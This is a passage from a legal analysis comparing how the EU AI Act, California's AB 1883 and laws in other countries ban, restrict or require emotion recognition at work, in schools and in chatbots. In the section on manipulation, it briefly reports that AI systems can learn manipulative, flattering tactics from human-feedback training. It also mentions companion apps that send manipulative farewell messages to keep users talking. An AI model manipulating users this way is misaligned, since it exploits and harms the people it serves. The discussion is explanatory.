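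Fatigue is harder to separate from emotion than the table suggests. The Commission counts boredom and a student's interest as emotions, but a bored employee and a tired one may both have drooping eyelids. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to make the ban difficult to apply, and notes that the Act doesn't specify whether a mood counts as an emotion. A product sold as a fatigue detector could give an employer much the same information as a boredom detector.

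### Biometric data and written text

The Commission's list of biometric signals covers gait, gestures, eye movements, heartbeats and brain activity as well as faces and voices. Typing rhythm belongs on the list because it is a behaviour that software can measure, but the typed words do not because they are content.

Words sometimes predict valence better than the voice does, so this line doesn't separate more accurate methods from less accurate ones. Under this ban, an employer could use a language model to look for resentment in every staff email, but could not look for it in how hard or fast the same employees typed. Data-protection and employment law may well forbid the email search, but that needs a separate assessment.

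Companies already rely on the distinction. Genesys, which sells call-centre software, says in *How does the EU emotion AI ban affect customer sentiment analysis* that its sentiment analysis falls outside the ban because it works from the language used. Buyers may find such claims hard to check. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* points out that vendors use words such as "sentiment", "frustration" and "empathy" for very different capabilities. One frustration score may come from a transcript and another from pitch and loudness, so a buyer needs to ask which data each score uses.

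A tool that transcribes a call and analyses only the words probably counts as text analysis. However, the Commission's example of text analysis concerns the tone of an article, and an authority could object that the transcript comes from an employee's voice.

### Work, education and the exceptions

The workplace includes any physical or virtual place where people do their work, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers, applicants and people on probation as well as employees. It is hard to say whether the ban would have covered HireVue's former facial analysis, because it didn't report an emotion. The ban probably doesn't cover the company's current system, which scores only transcribed answers, although the Act lists recruitment software as high-risk on separate grounds.

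Article 5(1)(f) has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission also accepts some uses of emotion recognition for training. A call centre may use it to train staff if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect anyone's assessment, promotion or working relationship. An education institution may use it in role-play for trainee actors or teachers if it can't influence their marks. These limits are sensible, but a court might not accept a third exception.

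The medical exception is narrow. It covers therapeutic systems only if they are certified medical devices, and the Commission says it does not cover general monitoring of well-being, job satisfaction or stress. An employer that used its staff's heart rates to detect burnout, for example, would break the ban even if it meant to help them. The exception does cover tools that help autistic people understand others' emotions or that improve accessibility for blind or deaf people.

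Safety means protecting life and health, not property. An employer may monitor stress or concentration if a lapse would create a specific danger, such as an accident with a dangerous machine or chemical. The employer must limit the monitoring to what is strictly necessary and consider less intrusive alternatives. It can't reuse the data to judge performance. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand.

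### Customers and staff on one call

The line between workers and customers causes most trouble in contact centres. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* describes a typical installation in which one program analyses the voices of both people on a call. The Act allows it to be used to detect impatience in the customer but not in the employee. Sales teams have the same problem. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) uses sentiment analysis of sales calls as one of its two case studies, and its lawyers expect the nuances of the Commission's interpretation to cause difficulties in practice.

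If the system records each person on a separate audio channel, the company can analyse only the customer's channel. Cameras in a shop or stadium can't separate people so easily. The Commission accepts that a system meant to spot aggressive visitors will sometimes also read the emotions of security staff. It considers such a system outside the ban if the system's main aim is not to assess employees, but the deployer must take precautions against screening staff and make sure they suffer no disadvantage.

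Employers could still use emotion readings of customers to judge staff. If the software finds that one employee's callers end up angry twice as often as a colleague's, a manager may rate that employee lower, even though the software never analysed an employee's voice. The ban doesn't clearly cover this. However, the Act classifies AI for managing workers as high-risk, so other rules could apply to such a ranking.

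### Intentions, secondary functions and two definitions

The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore thinks the ban seems to leave out intentions. Its example is software that watches an employee's face during meetings for signs that the employee intends to resign. The Forum also says, wrongly, that recital 44 doesn't mention intentions. The recital mentions them when it describes the risks, though its call for a ban refers only to people's "emotional state".

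The European Commission includes intentions in the ban, as the law firm Freshfields notes, and the Dutch data-protection authority agrees. The wording of the article and the Commission's own advice to read the bans narrowly support the think tank's view. An employer would still take a large risk by relying on that view, because software that predicts a resignation from someone's face would probably do so by detecting unhappiness.

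Another dispute is whether the ban covers products that read emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program that transcribes meetings but can also report the speakers' moods. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this unclear. The Commission's eye-tracking example partly settles the question, since an institution that also uses the software to detect anxiety breaks the ban whatever the software's main purpose.

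The provider's position is less clear. The Commission suggests in a footnote that the ability to infer emotions may be enough for the rules to apply when a provider puts a system on the market. Taken literally, that could cover almost any multimodal assistant sold to offices, because a user can ask it how a colleague sounds. Authorities will probably have to consider what the provider advertises and what the employer does with the system.

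The third dispute is about what makes data biometric. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition leaves out that condition. The difference matters for a camera that records only mouth position or a wristband that records only average pulse, since neither measurement is likely to identify anyone.

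The Commission applies the AI Act's definition of biometric data, which is broader than the GDPR's because it has no identification requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under recital 14, biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR, which would leave many emotion-reading systems outside the ban. The Commission's view is more convincing, because the legislators left out the identification requirement and systems can read emotions without identifying anyone. Even the broader definition covers only personal data, so a reading that nobody can link to a person may still fall outside it.

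### High-risk systems outside work and education

Emotion recognition that escapes the ban is high-risk, which means that it is legal but must meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives these examples:

- police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture"
- games that measure players' excitement or frustration
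- cameras that look for aggression in a concert audience
- call-centre software that detects customers' anger or satisfaction
- smart watches that tell their wearers how they feel

The watch counts even if only its wearer sees the result. The concert system counts because it reads individuals before it estimates the mood of the crowd. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated a system differently if it measured only the general noise and mood of a place.

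A company can't remove the high-risk label by having a person check the output. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which includes what the provider promises in its sales material. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. If a company splits the work between several programs, the Commission assesses them together.

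How EU law treats an AI companion depends heavily on the kind of data it uses. A companion that only exchanges text is not specifically on the high-risk list, but one that infers feelings from voice or video calls may be. The manipulative farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps were all text, so the rules on emotion recognition would not have applied to them.

The Commission published these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the examples could still change.

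### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other uses listed in Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites as the main reasons delays to technical standards and to the national arrangements for checking whether systems comply. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission's guidelines also missed their deadline of 2 February, and that more than 110 European businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

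Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change in the text, shows that the amendment left the wording of the ban at work and in education, Article 5(1)(f), unchanged. The amendment also added to the list of banned practices AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

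The delay leaves a 16-month gap. A shop that uses software to read its customers' emotions in 2026 must tell them, but the Act's high-risk requirements don't yet oblige the software's provider to test and document how well it works. The GDPR still applies.

### The duty to inform

Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must be clear, accessible to people with disabilities and given no later than the first exposure. It must reach everyone the system analyses, including children. The duty covers later analysis of recordings as well as live analysis.

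Deployers can choose the form of the notice. A game might show a message before it starts, and a shop might put up a sign or an icon. For a similar duty covering software that sorts people by age, the Commission suggests a visible notice at every entrance to an exhibition room. A sign behind a shop's till would come too late if a camera had already analysed customers at the door.

The AI Act requires the deployer of an emotion recognition system to disclose only that the system is operating, not why it is used, how it classified anyone or how often it is wrong. Data-protection law may require the purpose and other details. A customer who learns from a sign that a camera is used for emotion recognition can't tell whether the system labelled them "angry" or whether that label changed the offer they received.

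Notifying people doesn't make a use legal, so an employer can't avoid the ban by telling its staff about the cameras. Police and other authorities don't have to inform people if the law permits them to use the system to detect, prevent or investigate crimes, subject to safeguards. The Commission considers the general rules on police powers sufficient for this exception, whereas the Act's other transparency exceptions require a law that explicitly authorises secrecy.

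### Bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability

The ban on harmful manipulation doesn't depend on biometric data, so it could cover the earlier example of an airline that infers a customer's distress from short, misspelt messages and responds with an expensive ticket and a countdown clock. The workplace ban on emotion recognition and the high-risk rules would not cover it.

That ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

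A false countdown might satisfy the first condition. Significant harm would be harder to show if the customer merely paid €80 too much for a ticket, but easier if the software used the same tactic to sell a distressed person a loan they could not repay. The legislators counted serious effects on finances and on physical or psychological health as significant harm, and wrote that harm may build up over time. A companion app that keeps a lonely user talking for another minute does little harm once, but it might do serious harm if it did so every night for a year.

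The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate users. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they win approval during training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues produced this behaviour in experiments with simulated users. A provider has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions. A company that tested its model for flattery before release would therefore be in a stronger position than one that looked only at users' ratings.

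The separate ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Distress is not listed, although long-term depression might count as a disability. Extreme poverty counts as an economic situation, but an ordinary traveller who panics at an airport would probably not be protected by this ban. It therefore doesn't cover the short-lived states that emotion recognition is particularly suited to finding.

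Consumer law may protect that traveller better. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices bans those that cause consumers economic harm, whether or not they use AI. The AI Act's legislators wrote that ordinary, lawful advertising is not manipulation in itself.

### Budapest Bank, fines and enforcement

The best-known European case on emotion recognition came before the ban. In 2022, the Hungarian data-protection authority examined Budapest Bank's use of AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees, and found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles. It fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

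The authority's reasoning about staff resembles the reasoning behind the later ban. It held that the bank should have weighed employees' interests separately because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, without explicitly classifying them as biometric. The case suggests that the GDPR can apply to practices that Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act does not ban, including emotion analysis of customers.

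Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million, or up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can make. If a case affects several countries, the national authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this enforcement system as highly fragmented and decentralised.

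No fine under the emotion-recognition ban appears to be public so far. Employers may be complying, or employees may not know about the analysis and so can't complain. Authorities also have few settled precedents. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each situation needs its own assessment.

The Dutch data-protection authority interprets the rules fairly strictly for employers. It applies them to home offices, distance learning, recruitment and applications for education, and to identifying an emotion as well as inferring one. In a public consultation, the American privacy group EPIC supported the authority's approach but asked for clearer wording and exceptions. Companies that operate in several countries may find it safest to follow the strictest authority until a court rules.

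### One voice assistant in three places

Suppose a company sells a voice assistant that answers questions and labels each speaker "calm", "annoyed" or "distressed" from the sound of the voice.

| Rule | Office staff | Shop customers | Clinic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Duty to inform | Can't make the use legal | Applies | Applies |
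| High-risk requirements from December 2027 | Can't make the use legal | Apply | Apply |
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | Apply | Apply | Apply, but lawful treatment is allowed |

In the office, the employer can't use the labels, even if only the employee sees them, unless the exception for safety or medical reasons or the Commission's allowance for training applies. In a chemical plant, the assistant could warn a distressed worker to stop before an accident. The employer would then have to tell the worker about the system, and the high-risk requirements would also apply from December 2027. If the assistant detected only shouting, without inferring mood, it would not be an emotion recognition system.

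The shop's assistant could pass an annoyed customer to a member of staff, but the shop would have to give notice of the emotion recognition and prevent the assistant from assessing employees who talk near it. If the assistant used the label "distressed" to choose which customers to offer an expensive credit agreement, the shop could also break the ban on manipulation.

A doctor in the clinic could use the label when examining a patient, because the ban protects the clinic's staff, not its patients. The clinic could not use the same assistant to look for burnout among its nurses. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on who is speaking as well as where the assistant is used.

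If the company removed the voice analysis and inferred the same three labels from typed messages, the emotion recognition rules (the ban, the duty to inform and the high-risk rules) would no longer apply in any of the three places, although the labels might be just as accurate or more so. The assistant could still be high-risk for another reason, for instance if the employer used it to evaluate staff.

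### Too narrow or too broad

The strongest argument that the law is too narrow is still the data-protection bodies' call for a general ban. The legislators doubted the science of emotion recognition in every setting but banned its use in only two. A police camera that wrongly classifies someone as aggressive could lead to an arrest or an injury, which is usually worse than a bad report to a manager. The person also can't walk away from a police officer any more easily than from a job. Yet the Act only restricts such cameras, and the police may not have to tell the person about them.

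Supporters of the narrower ban can answer that other settings vary more. A customer can often choose another shop, and a patient may benefit from an emotion reading that a doctor checks. This is a good reason not to ban emotion recognition everywhere, but it is a poor defence of police use. It also doesn't explain why the ban should cover software that infers an employee's emotions from the way they type but not from the emails they write.

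The ban can also look too broad. It has no exception for consent, so an employer can't offer staff a voluntary tool that privately tells them when they sound stressed. The Commission also treats software that monitors the emotional tone of video meetings as banned, even if its purpose is to prevent conflict. Workers could still use a watch or an app privately, because the Act doesn't impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

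An exception for employees who consent would be risky, since they may agree because they fear for their jobs. An exception for tools whose readings never leave the employee's device would be easier to defend, though it would need strict checks. The evidence on emotion recognition gives little reason to think that workers lose much without these tools. The gaps in the ban for police work and employees' written messages look more serious than that loss.

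National governments can close only some of these gaps. The Act lets member states adopt laws that protect workers better, so a country could probably ban emotion analysis of employees' emails or remove the medical exception at work. It generally prevents member states from restricting AI systems in other ways, so a national ban on emotion recognition in shops would probably need a change in EU law.

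## Bans and limits outside the European Union

California has adopted a law much like the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026), and it is now chapter 853 of that year's statutes. Some articles from October still describe the bill as unsigned.

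The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict their emotional states, or to collect neural data (data from measuring activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system). AB 1883 sets no start date. California laws take effect by default on 1 January of the following year, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, so the ban should apply from 1 January 2027.

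### Who must comply and what a breach costs

An employer is anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through an agent. The definition covers private companies, labour contractors and the businesses that hire through them. It also covers the state government, cities, counties, public universities and school districts.

California's law protects only employees. It does not cover a delivery driver who works as an independent contractor or, going by its wording, a job applicant. An employer could therefore use software to read applicants' faces in a video interview, as HireVue's once did, without breaking this law. The EU ban protects both groups. The EU also forbids selling such systems for use at work, whereas California's law binds only employers, so vendors can still offer them.

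Defence and aerospace employers have a limited exemption. It covers the development of aircraft, and of products or services for military, space or national security purposes. The tool must also be reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. For example, a missile manufacturer could not use the exemption to monitor its canteen staff's moods unless a federal rule or contract called for it.

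The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't define a violation. If a call centre runs voice-analysis software on 200 employees who each take 60 calls a day, the maximum fine could be $500 for using the software at all, $100,000 if each employee counts as a violation, or $6 million for a single day if each call does. Lawmakers removed the words "per employee" from an early version that set the penalty "per employee for each violation", which gives employers an argument for the lower figures. Courts can also order an employer to stop and can award punitive damages and legal fees, which may matter more to a large company than the fine.

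California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the ban. The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated the commissioner's costs at $2.6 million in the first year and $2.5 million a year after that, partly because the office is used to enforcing rules on wages and retaliation, not regulating how employers use technology. Prosecutors' general power to enforce the Labor Code expires on 1 January 2029 unless the legislature extends it.

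### What lawmakers took out

The bill began as a much wider limit on surveillance at work. The successive versions show how it shrank.

| Amended in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Removed a definition that tied emotion recognition to biometric data and physical state; added a safety clause |
| 18 May | Narrowed the limits on facial recognition; added the defence exemption |
| 2 July | Dropped the bans on inferences from gait and on inferring protected activity or status; dropped the remaining limit on facial recognition |
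| 13 August | Dropped independent contractors and employees' right to sue |
| 21 August | Banned tools used "for" inferring emotion instead of tools "capable of" it; made enforcement by the commissioner optional |

Dropping the gait provision doesn't legalise software that infers anger from how an employee walks, because that software still infers an emotional state. But under this law, an employer may now use gait to guess at other things, such as an injury.

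The loss of the provision on protected activity may matter more. That provision would have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer who was likely to join a union. The bill now covers a product like the "union vulnerability index" that its union sponsor described only if the product works by inferring individuals' emotions.

The change from "capable of" to "for" kept a large amount of ordinary software outside the ban. The July wording could have banned monitoring staff with a multimodal assistant even if nobody asked it about their emotions. The final wording bans this only if the employer uses the assistant to infer emotions. The distinction is sensible, but it makes breaches harder to prove because an investigator has to find out what a manager asked the software to do.

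Employees may still be able to sue over violations of AB 1883, although the August amendment removed individuals' right to sue from the bill. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that, of the session's AI and privacy bills, only a law on children's chatbots gives individuals that right. Yet the final text of AB 1883 still lists "an employee" among those who may recover the penalty. California's Private Attorneys General Act also lets employees sue for civil penalties when an employer breaks the Labor Code, which includes AB 1883. Lawyers for employees will probably sue under that act, and a court will have to decide whether the legislature meant to prevent such suits.

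Accounts written while the bill was still changing may be unreliable. In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), published on 4 September, the California Farm Bureau told members that the bill created a private right to sue, although an amendment had removed that right three weeks earlier. It also warned of severe restraints on monitoring productivity and access to worksites. The final text restricts neither unless the tool also infers emotion or collects neural data.

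### Whether the ban covers written messages

California's wording seems to cover written text, which the EU ban leaves out. It defines a surveillance tool as any system that collects, or helps to collect, employees' "data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics, or behaviors" other than through direct observation by a person. Emails are communications, and the ban on inferring emotional states does not specify which signals the inference must use.

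The bill's history supports this reading. Until 13 April, it defined emotion recognition as the analysis of biometric data and physical state, with facial expressions, tone of voice, gait, heart rate and skin conductance as examples. Lawmakers deleted that definition without replacing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new wording "largely technology neutral". Local governments complained that workplace chat platforms such as Teams and Slack counted as surveillance tools, so opponents also thought the bill covered written messages.

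In August, the bill's author, Isaac Bryan, still described emotion recognition as the use of biometric data, giving tone of voice, facial expression, heart rate and skin conductance as examples. A court that found the wording unclear might take that as a sign that legislators meant to cover only biometric data. I think the plain wording is more likely to prevail, because the legislature took a biometric limit out of the bill.

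Even then, it would be unclear whether the law covers several practices. A program that scans every message for signs of anger fits the definition well. A manager who pastes one email into a chatbot and asks whether its writer is upset is a harder case, because she received the email in the ordinary way and the chatbot may not be "collecting" anything. Software that reports only the average mood of a department may also fall outside the law, which refers to an individual's emotional state, though the software might have to score each person's messages to calculate the average.

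"Emotional state" has no definition either, and California has no equivalent of the Commission's long list of boundary cases. A vendor of call-coaching software could argue that its product measures how cheerful a voice sounds, which is expressed emotion, and makes no claim about how the employee feels. That defence would be harder to make in court because Bryan named this kind of software as an example of what the bill would regulate. Burger King's headset assistant has a stronger defence as long as it only counts polite phrases.

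### How far the safety clause goes

The law does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This wording can be read as either allowing or prohibiting emotion recognition for safety.

On the first reading, the clause permits any tool used to ensure safety, as well as any other tool that stays outside the ban. An employer could then infer a crane operator's distress to prevent an accident. On the second reading, the condition at the end of the clause applies to safety tools too, so they are legal only if they don't infer emotions or collect neural data. The clause would then only confirm that ordinary cameras and alarms remain legal.

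The amendments support the first reading. From April until 2 July, the bill allowed safety tools only if they contained no AI that made inferences from a worker's emotions. Lawmakers then deleted that condition, and courts often assume that a deletion was meant to change something. The second reading would also make the whole clause redundant, since a tool outside the ban is legal anyway. HR Dive, summarising the bill before the governor signed it, likewise reported that it would permit surveillance tools used to ensure safety.

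The Assembly committee's explanation in April supports the second reading. It said the clause was there to show that surveillance technology in general was not banned, as long as employers didn't use it for the prohibited purposes. The committee was describing the earlier wording, but the later summaries of amendments don't mention a new freedom to read emotions for safety, which would be an odd omission. The first reading would also make the exception very loose. The EU's exception requires a specific danger, whereas this one could cover an employer who simply says that stressed staff make mistakes.

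EU and California rules differ greatly on the brain-wave headbands that some mining companies use to detect tired drivers. The EU ban doesn't cover fatigue detection. A headband that uses AI collects neural data whatever it is used to detect, so it is legal in California only if the safety clause works as an exception. California's neural-data rule doesn't cover a camera that detects drooping eyelids, and its emotion rule probably doesn't either.

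### The arguments over AB 1883

The unions argued that AI monitoring is intrusive because it never pauses, as a human supervisor must, and because it turns heart rate, sweat and facial expressions into evidence against "unproductive" workers. They also warned that emotion software may misread cultural differences and label some ways of speaking as aggressive. Research on faces gives good support to the concern about errors, while the objection to intrusion doesn't depend on how accurate the software is.

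Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called California's new worker laws a breakthrough and said employers had faced "literally no rules of the road" on electronic monitoring (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). Her second claim is slightly overstated, since California already restricted recordings in changing rooms and some uses of personal data, but none of those rules was aimed at reading emotions.

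Counties, cities and business groups objected mainly that the bill was too broad. They feared it would restrict key fobs, security cameras and fraud investigations, and public employers added that their staff already had bargaining rights and due process. Fresno County warned of lawsuits by employees and of penalties multiplied by the size of the workforce. Much of this criticism concerned provisions that lawmakers later removed. Key fobs, for example, don't infer emotions. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* calls the definitions broad, but the ban it describes covers only the two targets that lawmakers kept.

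Fresno County also wanted to be able to respond to threats of violence at work. This objection still has merit, since software that flagged agitated employees might occasionally give a useful warning. But so few employees become violent that most flags would probably be false. If one employee in 10,000 is about to become violent, and the software catches 90% of such people while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, about 100 of every 101 flags will be for harmless employees. A manager who acted on the flags would harm many of these employees for each attack prevented.

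SB 947, a companion law signed on the same day as AB 1883, covers some cases that AB 1883 does not. It stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. If a system gave an employee a low "friendliness" score without inferring her emotions, she would have no claim under AB 1883, but SB 947 would prevent her employer from firing her on the score alone.

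### Other American rules

Since August 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has forbidden licensed therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The ban would cover a program that reads session transcripts, because it isn't limited to faces or voices. This is stricter than EU law, which lets a clinic use AI to read its patients' emotions. Therapy is a strange setting for the strictest rule, because a therapist can ask the client whether the reading is right, which isn't possible with a shop camera.

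Biometric-privacy laws can restrict emotion recognition without mentioning it. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, for example, requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The act may well cover software that maps the corners of the mouth, but it may not cover software that measures the loudness and tempo of speech without creating a voiceprint. Even where the act applies, it allows the practice with consent, so it gives little protection to people who need a job and can't easily refuse.

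Illinois also regulates the hiring stage, which AB 1883 does not cover. Since 2020, employers that use AI to analyse applicants' recorded interviews have had to tell applicants beforehand, explain in general terms what the AI evaluates, and get their consent.

The United States has federal guidance but no federal ban aimed at emotion recognition. A Federal Trade Commission policy statement of May 2023 covers technology claimed to determine someone's personality, aptitude or demeanour from biometric information. The commission warned that unsupported claims about accuracy can be deceptive, and that a company may act unfairly if it fails to assess foreseeable harm before using such technology. The guidance puts more pressure on marketing than on use. For example, a vendor that disclosed that its software was right 60% of the time would face little risk from the warning about deception.

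### Britain, South Korea, Brazil and China

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued a warning about emotion-analysis technology in October 2022 but did not ban it. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said that the technology might not work yet, or ever, and that the office had not seen any that met data-protection requirements. UK law gives biometric data extra protection only when an organisation uses it to identify someone, so a camera that reads expressions without identifying people may fall under the general rules on fairness, necessity and accuracy. Breaking those rules can still lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

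South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring and in assessing school pupils. The act doesn't single out emotion recognition, but it could cover an emotion score used for either purpose.

Brazil has a rare, narrow ban on commercial use of emotion recognition. Its 2025 statute on children and adolescents online, which took effect in March 2026, forbids companies to use emotional analysis to target advertising at minors. The ban applies whether or not the analysis uses biometric signals, so it would cover a game that inferred from a child's typed messages that she was lonely and then showed her an advertisement. It does not protect adults. Brazil's Senate also passed a general AI bill in December 2024 that classified biometric emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it, but that vote alone did not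 make it law.

China's Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data, and all personal data about children under 14, as sensitive. An organisation must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need to handle sensitive data, and if it relies on consent, it must get consent specifically for handling that data. The law has no separate rule on emotions, so much the same test applies to using a camera to record anger as to using one to record attendance.

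### Schools

Outside the EU, rules on schools tend to restrict identification more than emotion inference. New York State's education department banned facial recognition in schools in September 2023. The state's definition covers technology that helps establish who someone is, so the ban might not cover a classroom camera that scores pupils' attention without identifying them.

California's AB 1883 bars school districts, as employers, from using AI to monitor their teachers' moods. It doesn't protect pupils, because they are not employees, so it would allow a district to use a system like the one in Hangzhou to monitor pupils as long as the system didn't read the teacher.

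In September 2019, in response to public concern about such systems, an official at China's education ministry said that it would curb and regulate facial recognition in schools and urged schools to collect as little pupil data as possible. For younger pupils, the later data law also required the consent of a parent or guardian. Parents can therefore refuse in principle, which Californian parents cannot do under AB 1883, though refusing a school's request may be difficult.

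### The rules compared

| Place and rule | Status | Setting | Signals | Main exceptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act ban | In force | Work and education | Biometric | Medical, safety | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| California, AB 1883 | From January 2027 | Employees | Any, on a plain reading | Federal defence and aerospace work; safety, disputed | $500 per violation, plus possible damages |
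| Illinois, therapy act | In force | Licensed therapy | Any | None for detecting emotion | $10,000 per violation |
| Illinois, biometric act | In force | Private companies | Face geometry, voiceprints | Written consent | $5,000 in damages, or actual losses if higher |
| US, FTC statement | Guidance | Consumer markets | Biometric | Not a ban | Usually an order before any fine |
| UK, data-protection law | In force, with a 2022 warning | All organisations | Any personal data | Not a ban | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
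| Brazil, child protection statute | In force | Advertising to minors | Any | None for this use | 10% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per breach |
| China, data law | In force | All organisations | Any personal data | Not a ban | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |

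## Laws that require machines to detect distress or fatigue

New cars and lorries in the European Union must warn drivers who look down for too long, so in practice they have a camera pointed at the driver's face. A haulage company may not use that camera to infer whether its driver is angry. Companion chatbots in California and New York must respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and in China they must also act when a user's emotions become extreme.

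These laws require something close to what other laws forbid, and the legal distinction depends largely on what the software has to work out. A chatbot only has to recognise a statement to respond to "I want to kill myself", but it has to infer an emotion the person hasn't named if it concludes that they are in despair because their messages have become short and bleak. The European Commission doesn't count physical states such as drowsiness as emotions.

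| Law | What to detect | Signal | Required response | Records | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses | Conversation | Referral to a crisis service | Yearly count of referrals, without names | No outside check |
| New York, Article 47 | The same | Conversation | Referral to a crisis service | No report | No outside check |
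| China, Interim Measures | Extreme emotions, danger to life, major financial loss, dependence | Not specified | Calming messages, help, a call to an emergency contact | Logs and contact details | Provider's own assessment, which a regulator reviews |
| EU, drowsiness | Sleepiness | Steering or lane position | Warning | Only what the system needs, then deletion | Maker's tests, which a technical service checks |
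| EU, distraction | Looking down | Direction of gaze | Warning | The same | Spot checks |

### California and New York

Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, in force since January 2026, a company may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol that keeps it from producing suicidal content and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), which took effect two months earlier, requires a companion chatbot to have a protocol to take "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" expressions of suicidal thoughts.

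Neither law requires a chatbot to guess at feelings the user hasn't expressed. But Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that New York's law doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm. A program that looks only for explicit statements would miss "I won't be a burden much longer", which would alarm a clinician. New York's lawmakers knew about emotion recognition but didn't require companies to use it. Their definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, cover software that reads emotional signals in text, audio or video, whereas the EU's definition leaves out text.

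An earlier version of California's bill would have required regular audits by an independent third party and a yearly count of how often operators detected suicidal thoughts, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers then replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters, a later Legislature analysis shows. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

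A count of referrals reveals little about a detector's accuracy. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts. One company's detector finds 900 of them and raises 100 false alarms, while the other's finds 300 and raises 700 false alarms. Both companies would report 1,000 referrals. The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't define those methods or set a minimum score.

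The penalties encourage companies to refer too many people to helplines rather than too few. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue, and in New York the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it costs the company almost nothing. Erring towards too many referrals is probably right as long as the only consequence is a message on the user's own screen.

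### China

China's draft rules of December 2025 went much further. William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI* describes a duty to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and to have a person take over the conversation when a user clearly expressed an intention to commit suicide. The final Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI (2026), in force since 15 July 2026, contain neither requirement.

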